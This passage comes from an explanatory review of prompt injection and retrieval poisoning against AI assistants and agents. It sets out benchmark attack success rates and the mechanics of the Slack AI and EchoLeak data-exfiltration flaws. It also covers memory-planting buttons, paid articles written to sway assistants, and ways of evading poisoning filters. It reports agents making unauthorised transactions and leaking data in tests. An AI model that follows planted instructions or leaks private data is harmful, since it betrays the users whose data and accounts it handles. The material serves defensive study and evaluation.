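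Gray Swan, which ran the competition, maintains a benchmark of successful attacks from it and later rounds. Developers cite the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results for Claude Opus 5 and several competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cover. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

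| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

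GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates, so the tests must have differed, and these figures can't be used to rank Opus 5 against Astra. Each can only be compared with Sol in its own test, where Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's. Open-weight models do much worse on the tracker. Besides Nemotron, Fakti.bg lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. A company that runs such a model on its own files would have to add its own protection.

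The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If $p_b$ is the chance that one attack succeeds in scenario *b*, attempts are independent and there are *B* scenarios, then the average chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_b)^n \right]$$

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every scenario had that rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time. The reported figure is 2.0%, which suggests that the successes are concentrated in a few weak scenarios. An attacker who knew which scenarios were weak would do much better than average.

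The attack success rate also depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed directly into a chat better than those arriving through tools and outside content.

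Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, an automated attacker that adapted its approach had 100 attempts per environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an early set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

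Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest. Dziemian and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that beat defences for which the reported attack success rate was 0%.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to give instructions different authority depending on their source. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text in a retrieved document should not redirect the model at all. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name that learned to find successful attacks through self-play. OpenAI uses these attacks to train other models to resist them.

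In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. GPT-Red also generated the attacks for those tests, so they may resemble the attacks used in training. At a failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks reached a success rate of 8.5% with safeguards on. The two tests use different scenarios, but the gap suggests that resistance to one attacker only partly carries over to others.

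In the competition, Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, was less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Dziemian and colleagues found that model family and training affected robustness more than general ability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

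This kind of training could make a model less useful if it taught the model to ignore every instruction in a document. A user may want an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to do what a colleague's email asks. The model must work out which instructions the user wants it to follow. OpenAI says its training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

### Marking retrieved text as data

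A developer who cannot retrain a model can mark retrieved text more clearly and tell the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues called this "spotlighting" in 2024. It adds little to the prompt's length and works with closed models. *ASIDE* (2025) separates instructions from retrieved text in the model's architecture instead of the prompt, so only someone who can modify the model can use it.

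The competition shows that labels don't reliably stop models from following injected instructions. In the tool-use scenarios, models followed injected text even though it arrived in the results of tool calls, separate from the user's message. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that imitated formatting marks or earlier messages in the conversation were among the most effective, at around 30%. An attacker can try to copy any mark made of ordinary tokens. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

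*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* includes a stricter option that confines answers to quoted passages with citations. This leaves less room for an injected instruction to change the answer, but it also prevents the model from drawing conclusions that no single passage states. For example, the model could not tell a user how much Larkfield's revenue rose between two years if each source gave only one year's figure.

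### Limiting what an agent can do

The remaining approach assumes that some injections will succeed and restricts what the system can do afterwards. The simplest restriction is to withhold tools the system does not need. If a system that summarises web pages has no email tool, an attacker cannot use it to send email.

If an agent does need such powers, the developer can require it to ask the user before taking important steps. OpenAI tested this kind of policy in simulated workplaces, using tasks designed to make mistakes likely. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes.

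| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol most, especially with payments, but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. These tasks were difficult because of ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, so the results are only indirect evidence about injected instructions. Each confirmation request also interrupts the user, and people who receive many of them may start approving them without reading.

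Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Larkfield's latest invoice if it is under $500. One part of the system receives only this request and sets the steps: find the amount, compare it with $500, and pay the account already on file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only a number. Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a payment to someone else's account, because the steps were set before any model read the invoice.

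Such a system is less flexible because it cannot carry out a request like "do whatever the accountant's email asks", where the steps depend on untrusted text. It also does not protect against false data. If someone has changed the amount on the invoice from $300 to $450, the agent will follow its plan correctly and pay $150 too much.

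## Manipulated sources observed on the web and in deployed assistants

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the false documents and hidden instructions themselves. To learn what other people plant and how much of it reaches users, researchers have scanned web pages for injected instructions, traced paid articles to the accounts behind them, published harmless falsehoods on the live web, and asked commercial assistants thousands of questions. They counted attempts, citations or answers, but did not measure how many people were harmed.

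### Scans for hidden instructions

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first used software to find typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

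The team found prank instructions for assistants to change their tone, requests to add context to summaries, and instructions to promote the site's own business. Some site owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and most of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting.

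Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers and doesn't say whether it adjusted the figure for differences in size between the snapshots.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani describes ten live sites with instructions for agents to send a $5,000 payment, delete files, reveal a secret key or credit the site's author. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some look more like jokes or exercises. The text about the secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest.

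Sewani argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tooling, though people may have copied a well-known phrase. The report also describes these cases as leading to real actions, but it documents only the text on the pages, not any agent following it. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages. Help Net Security compared the two reports in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

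In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the absolute numbers that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed all 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

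The researchers added examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table groups the instructions by apparent purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so they appear in several rows.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
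| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators placed 78% of the instructions on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but an operator who tells a crawler to return random numbers may only want it to stop copying the site. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, which fits Sewani's observation about shared wording, but the same wording could recur without an organised attacker.

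Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed them up to 8% of the time. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2 to 1.1%. Converting pages to plain text, as many RAG systems do, may therefore remove cues that help a model recognise that an instruction comes from the page.

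All three searches relied on known phrases, so they mostly found the crudest attempts. In the public competition on hijacking agents, some of the most effective attacks imitated formatting marks or earlier messages, which a phrase search could miss. The two Common Crawl scans also exclude private files, email and most social media.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. This memory works like a small private corpus, and companies have tried to write to it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to insert content into assistants' memory, from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and law.

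The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or similar links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request the user expects, for a summary of the page, and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Unlike a poisoned web page, the stored entry can affect answers even when the assistant retrieves nothing from the company's site.

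All 31 were real businesses, including one security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company's marketing staff could add them without knowing anything about attacks. An assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust what strangers write in its comment section.

Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It reported that it had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. Users can usually inspect and delete what an assistant has stored. Microsoft sells security software, and its report includes search queries for customers who use it.

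### Paid articles written for assistants

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing content so that AI assistants retrieve and repeat it. Some of this is harmless, such as making a product page clearer. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated a network of accounts in China that publishes promotional articles for paying clients.

To find the network, the researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three publishing platforms for the other brands that those accounts promoted. This led to more accounts, which they kept if the posting seemed coordinated, for instance if several accounts wrote about the same small brand within a day. They repeated this until searches turned up few new accounts, and ended up with 3,755. The 1,985 accounts that they analysed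 had published 466,357 apparent advertisements.

Only the two ordered articles were certainly paid for. Software classified the rest, mostly from their titles. An annotator agreed with 89% of these labels in a sample of 153 articles, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (kappa = 0.52). The total is therefore an estimate, and it could be too low because the search probably missed accounts.

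The network mainly publishes ranked lists that answer a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best, and put the client first. On its core accounts on the platform Bilibili, lists rose from 16% of these advertisements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The accounts pose as news organisations or specialists, but the median one has only 9 followers on Bilibili, which suggests that the advertisements are meant more for search engines and assistants than for subscribers.

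Tang, Wang and colleagues then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the kinds of questions that the articles answer. Known accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% when counting copies on other sites and every page that names the client, though some of those pages must be genuine coverage.

In a second test with eight of the assistants, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, so the 52% rate does not establish that the articles are effective, although the abstract presents the work as demonstrating this. The body of the paper describes the naming rate as a measure of association.

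One case offers better evidence of an effect because it involves an unusual phrase, which is much easier to trace than a brand name that honest reviewers also use. When asked to rank road bike makers, Wenxin described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts. The "king" is a client of the network, and the phrase appears in the titles of 254 Bilibili articles from 107 accounts. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

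These articles fit the definition of corpus poisoning even if everything in them is true, because the vendor plants them to change answers. Chinese regulators see the practice as a consumer-protection problem. In March 2026, a national television programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against AI misuse, in which it described malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning.

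Older search spam seems to work less well on assistants. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attacks on search rankings, while methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft doesn't give the original rate, so the absolute increase could be small. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) also cites research in which retrieval removed conventional spam but manipulation aimed at the language model still worked.

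### Falsehoods published as demonstrations

In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Netcraft, several major AI search products repeated the claim, and *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) names ChatGPT as one of them. One page was enough because other sources were unlikely to cover the topic.

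Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* tested assistants with conflicting sources about an invented brand. The brand had an official page of questions and answers, and an article on the blogging site Medium contradicted it in the style of an investigation. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all presented the article's false founder and location as fact. Another assistant never made anything up, but it never used the official page either.

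The assistants' choice had some justification, because an independent investigation is often a better source on a company than the company's own website, and nothing else on the web could have settled the matter. A real brand with customers, press coverage and public records would be harder to misrepresent. Ahrefs sells tools for search marketing, so it benefits if companies worry about how assistants describe them.

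ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a similar test by the marketing agency Fractl, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. The average may be far lower than this maximum. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so a single answer is weak evidence of how an assistant usually responds.

### Flaws in assistants that search private data

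A workplace assistant may retrieve private messages and files along with text from outsiders. Security researchers have disclosed flaws in two such products that would have let an attacker extract private data by planting text.

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor described a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack. Slack AI could answer from a user's private messages and from any public channel in the company's workspace, including channels the user had never joined. An attacker with an account in the workspace could post an instruction in a public channel. If a user later asked about a password or key in their private messages, the assistant could retrieve both the private message and the attacker's post, and follow the instruction. It would then show the user a link containing the secret, and clicking the link would send the secret to the attacker.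 Slack said it had patched the flaw and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click anything. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with confidential data and include some of that data in the address of an image. The victim's software would then send the data out by trying to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

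Both attacks worked only if the assistant read an outsider's text and private data in the same prompt, then produced output that could carry data out of the company. Neither would have worked if the assistant could not display links or load images from outside addresses. The researchers showed that the whole chain worked in a product companies were using, which scanning web pages cannot establish. They did not find criminals exploiting it.

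### Fake shops and dead links

In June 2026, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was directing shoppers to copies of well-known retailers' websites. The sources for one answer included two copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's site, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026). After Ask Silver reported the sites, OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT's search index. OpenAI did not specify any long-term measures against new copies, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*.

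In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It collected 6,795 answers and checked the 4,437 websites in them for signs of fraud, such as suspicious redirects and prices. A site that Podqi considered risky appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

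Of the 718 sites that Podqi flagged as risky, Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* lists 351 as fraudulent and 367 as inactive. An inactive site can't take anyone's money, though a scammer could buy its address later. The percentages of risky answers also include answers that mentioned a site to warn about it. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers, so about 6% of all its answers showed a risky site without one. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that Perplexity warned in only 2% of such cases, so excluding them hardly changes its 15%.

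Across the three assistants, 57% of the risky answers presented the site as a place to shop. Questions about regional websites produced risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. Some of the brands had no regional shops, so the assistant had no correct page to find. Questions about where to buy a brand produced fewer risky sites (6%), but only one of those 82 answers contained a warning.

Podqi wrote the questions and chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates don't apply to shopping questions in general. It also used different AI models to classify the websites in the two rounds of the test. Infobae notes that one of the brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client.

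OpenAI responded that it was improving its protections. Google welcomed Gemini's result and pointed out that Gemini shows links so that users can check its answers, though links help little when they lead to a fake shop. Perplexity said that it was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests and that it had never claimed to be right 100% of the time. It did not explain why it had given a wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy.

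Two other tests in 2026 used different questions and definitions. Searchable asked more than 72,000 questions about British retailers, and Netcraft asked how to reach the login pages of large banks and shops. Netcraft also tested Copilot and did not publish a separate rate for each assistant.

| Test | What counts as a bad link | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Gemini | All assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
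| Podqi, September | Fake shop, counterfeit seller or inactive site | 15% | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Searchable, July | Inactive site, copy or different business | 10% | 4% | 5% | about 7% |
| Netcraft, June | Active malicious site | – | – | – | 1.7% |

Perplexity had the most bad links in all three tests. It may search more widely or show more links per answer, but Podqi could not explain the difference.

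Netcraft's figure is the lowest and the closest to actual danger, because it includes only sites that attackers were running at the time. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28% were malicious. A user who opened one link at random would therefore face a much lower risk than 1.7%, but someone looking for a login page will probably open the first link, which in one Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. Netcraft, like Podqi, sells protection to brands.

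A 2025 test by Netcraft found that 34% of the sites AI assistants named didn't belong to the brand in question. Those assistants weren't searching the web, and many of the addresses were made up and unregistered. In 2026, the bad links increasingly came from pages the assistants had retrieved. Web search can correct a model's errors, but it also exposes users to manipulated pages.

None of these tests shows that scammers wrote their pages for assistants. Netcraft expects scammers to adopt GEO, but a fake shop aimed at search engine users can also appear in a chatbot's answer. The percentages therefore can't be read as success rates for corpus poisoning.

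### Whether the Pravda network shapes chatbot answers

Intent is also at the centre of a dispute about Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. One site has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Yet the network publishes millions of articles, and some researchers concluded that its intended audience was AI models. They call the tactic "LLM grooming".

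In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. Sadeghi, who wrote the audit with Isis Blachez, argues that the network floods the web so that models absorb its claims and repeat them as fact. Models could pick up the claims through training data or retrieval.

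Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because it finds no better source, not because the network has outcompeted reliable coverage.

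The two rates don't directly contradict each other. NewsGuard used only stories that the network was known to have spread, so its result is weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions about Russia or Ukraine. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots at different times. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* notes that NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so outsiders can't check whether the four that Alyukov and colleagues tested had done better than the rest. The later study used only 13 prompts, and its abstract describes the analysis as small-scale.

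Publicity may have changed the results too. UTS describes an informal test in late 2025 with two of NewsGuard's stories, one of which claimed that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. Once published, a fact-check fills the gap in coverage, so a prompt that misled chatbots in March may no longer do so.

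An attacker can exploit an information gap on purpose, so manipulation and information gaps can both contribute, although the titles of the two accounts suggest a choice between them. Lawfare argues that both do, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research on hostile states that may be targeting such gaps. The absence of reliable coverage explains why a retriever selects a Pravda page, but leaves open why someone published the page and whether they hoped that a chatbot would read it.

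The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues weakens the stronger claim that the network can override good reporting through volume alone. To test that claim directly, someone would have to ask the same questions with the network's pages removed from the search index and compare the answers. An assistant's operator could do this for retrieval, but outside researchers can't. Removing the pages from a model's training data would require retraining the model.

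### Agreement and disagreement with laboratory results

Answers about subjects with little coverage are easy to manipulate, both in the field and in the laboratory. The fictional products in the WARP attack on research agents had no genuine competitors, and the hot-dog ranking and the false article about the invented brand had few or none. In Podqi's test, risky sites appeared about twice as often for small brands as for large ones, even though nobody had planted them for the experiment.

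PoisonedRAG and Netcraft measured success over different sets of questions, so their rates are not directly comparable. PoisonedRAG changed the answers to around 90% or more of the questions that an attacker chose to target in the laboratory, whereas Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers to all the questions it asked. Attackers could have produced Netcraft's figure by targeting 2% of its questions and succeeding on 85% of them, or by targeting 17% and succeeding on 10%. Only the operators of assistants could tell these cases apart, by tracing which malicious pages their systems had considered and rejected.

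Attackers outside the laboratory also use different methods from researchers. Researchers try to succeed with as few texts as possible, sometimes one, and tailor the wording to the retriever and the model. The network in China publishes hundreds of thousands of ordinary-looking articles, because they are cheap to produce and a vendor can sell them in bulk. An operator who prepares only for single, carefully constructed documents may overlook many mediocre ones that make the same claim.

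Most experiments assume an attacker who wants a false answer or a harmful action, but many of the people observed in practice want to sell something or keep crawlers off their sites. The largest scan found 13 attempts at data theft, which suggests that such attacks are rare on public pages. It is weak evidence about private email, where an attacker can choose the victim and a flaw like EchoLeak would be far more useful.

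## Tests and guarantees of defences against planted documents

A defence against planted documents can check documents before the system indexes them, filter the passages that the retriever returns, limit how far any one passage can influence the answer, or trace a bad answer to the text that caused it. Few defences work at the first stage, where most attacks begin. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 focus on planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on protecting the corpus itself.

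A test of a defence should measure the attack success rate, how often the system answers correctly when nobody attacks it, and the false positive rate, which is the share of genuine passages the defence rejects. A low attack success rate alone does not show that a defence is useful, because a system that discarded every passage would also be immune to planted ones. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations and found that 12 gave no false positive rate for the settings the defence actually uses.

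### Signed documents

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) borrows a method from software distribution, where publishers sign programs so that users can detect tampering. A document's publisher computes a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and signs the hash, the source's name and the date with a secret key. The system checks the signature before indexing the document and rejects the document if the signature is missing or forged. It also removes invisible text and blocks any document that was more than 20% invisible text.

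Each source has a trust score $\tau$, from 1.0 for federal law to 0.1 for unknown sources. The retriever multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by $\tau^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much trust matters. With $\alpha = 1$, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3 scores 0.27. A tax agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust score of 0.8 scores 0.56, so it ranks higher.

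Signatures don't stop an insider who has a valid key, so RAGShield also compares the embedding of each new document with those of existing documents. It flags a new document if it resembles an authoritative one without being nearly identical, if too few other documents resemble it, or if its embedding is far from the average for its topic.

Patil tested this on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

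| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows how the defence works | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The content checks alone did as well as the whole system, so the test does not show that signatures add any protection. Signatures could still help against an outsider whose text passes the content checks.

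The reported false positive rate of 0% is also weak evidence. The content checks skip the established corpus, and the only new documents in the test were attacks, so the checks were never tested on a legitimate update. A notice that raises a tax allowance, for example, would cover the same topic as the old rule and contradict it. Patil reasons that real policy changes appear in several documents, but the first one to arrive would have no others to support it.

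In a further test, an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies in which one number had changed, such as 1789 for 1788. This attack succeeded on 17.5% of the questions. The content checks do not cover edits to existing documents, and these edits were too small for them to detect, since the altered versions had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. Patil suggests storing every document's hash and requiring new approval for any change, which would expose the edit unless the insider could also approve it. The checks also depend on a mostly clean starting corpus. The attack success rate was still 0% when 2% of the corpus was already false, but rose to 5.7% at 5% and 12.9% at 10%.

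Patil also offers a guarantee. If a share *p* of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one, then

$$\text{attack success rate} \le (1 - p) \times \text{attack success rate without the defence}$$

If every document must be signed, the formula gives an outsider a success rate of zero, which is plausible because the outsider cannot add anything. The formula is doubtful when only some documents are signed. If 99% were signed, it would put the success rate at a hundredth of its original value. But PoisonedRAG needed fewer than two planted texts per million, so the unsigned 1% could hold far more planted texts than an attacker needs.

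The checks take about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. The larger obstacle is organisational, because most government documents have no such signatures. Patil only simulated the signing. On the open web, a system that rejected unsigned pages would have little left to retrieve.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

A filter can work with unsigned sources because it examines the passages themselves. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks:

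- A second encoder computes new embeddings for the 50 retrieved passages. Software sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- Software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops the passage if they share too many words.
- A language model answers the question from memory, and the system drops passages that strongly contradict this answer without evidence of a legitimate update.

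By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree. Munir and colleagues planted five passages per question and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the questions. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. In the same order, the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 74%, from 13% to 58% and from 32% to 76%. Without an attack or a defence, it was 76%, 74% and 82%.

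The next table shows what each check contributed on Natural Questions. In the simple attack, the planted passages repeat the question. In the optimised attack, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and uses them to tune the planted passages.

| Checks in use | Simple attack succeeds | Optimised attack succeeds | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| Clusters | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
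| Shared words | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 s |
| Clusters and shared words | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
| Clusters and model's memory | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

The check for shared words accounts for nearly all the success against the simple attack, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question. When Munir and colleagues did this, the retriever still returned an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence and 32% with the first two checks. Adding the third check lowered the attack's success rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

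The third check works only for facts the model learned in training. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check was inconclusive every time and kept every passage. It would probably do the same for the revenue of a small company like Larkfield. If the model's knowledge is out of date, the check has to recognise a true passage as a legitimate update. But the attacks that need only one document, such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, imitate such updates.

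Clustering also needs enough passages to work. The attack succeeded on 85 to 93% of questions when the retriever returned five passages, but on 3 to 4% when it returned ten or more. Many systems retrieve five passages per question, and their operators could not rely on this defence.

### Clues that the tests supply

The results for shared words point to a wider problem, which is that a filter can score well on tests without recognising anything that a real attacker would need to include. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the targeted question at the start of every planted passage, and Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that 8 of the 21 evaluations used passages built this way. Another five had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In one of these, planted passages had 119 to 162 words and genuine ones always had 100, so counting words separated them almost perfectly.

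Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a filter that looks for unusual similarity to the question and uneven predictability within a passage, missed 19.1% of the planted passages before the change and 76.3% after it.

They also padded planted medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones. The first stage of TrustRAG, another filter, looks for passages that cluster together. It caught every planted passage at their original length but missed 82.7% of the padded ones.

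Kumar and Sahaym tested a detector of their own, which, like most detectors, scores each passage and rejects those above a threshold. It missed 98.6% of the longer planted passages. These still scored higher than genuine passages in about 95% of comparisons, but nearly all had fallen below the threshold. With a threshold that rejected 5% of genuine passages, the detector would have missed 32.1%. Reporting only how well it ranks passages would have hidden this failure.

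They also measured how many genuine passages each filter rejects, averaged over general, medical, financial and legal collections. One filter follows *ReliabilityRAG*, which looks for a set of retrieved documents that don't contradict each other and prioritises the more reliable ones. Its guarantee holds only for a limited number of bad documents.

| Filter | Genuine passages rejected | Time per question |
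|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the text | 0.3% | 0.50 s |
| RAGDefender, which uses clusters and shared terms | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.49 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 0.13 s |
| Contradiction check from *ReliabilityRAG* | 42.0% | 7.26 s |

The first filter rejects few genuine passages, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions because a language model had written them in fluent prose. The contradiction check catches planted passages but also rejects many genuine ones, probably because honest sources often appear to disagree too. The times were measured on an ordinary processor without a graphics card and would be shorter on better hardware.

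### Answering from each passage separately

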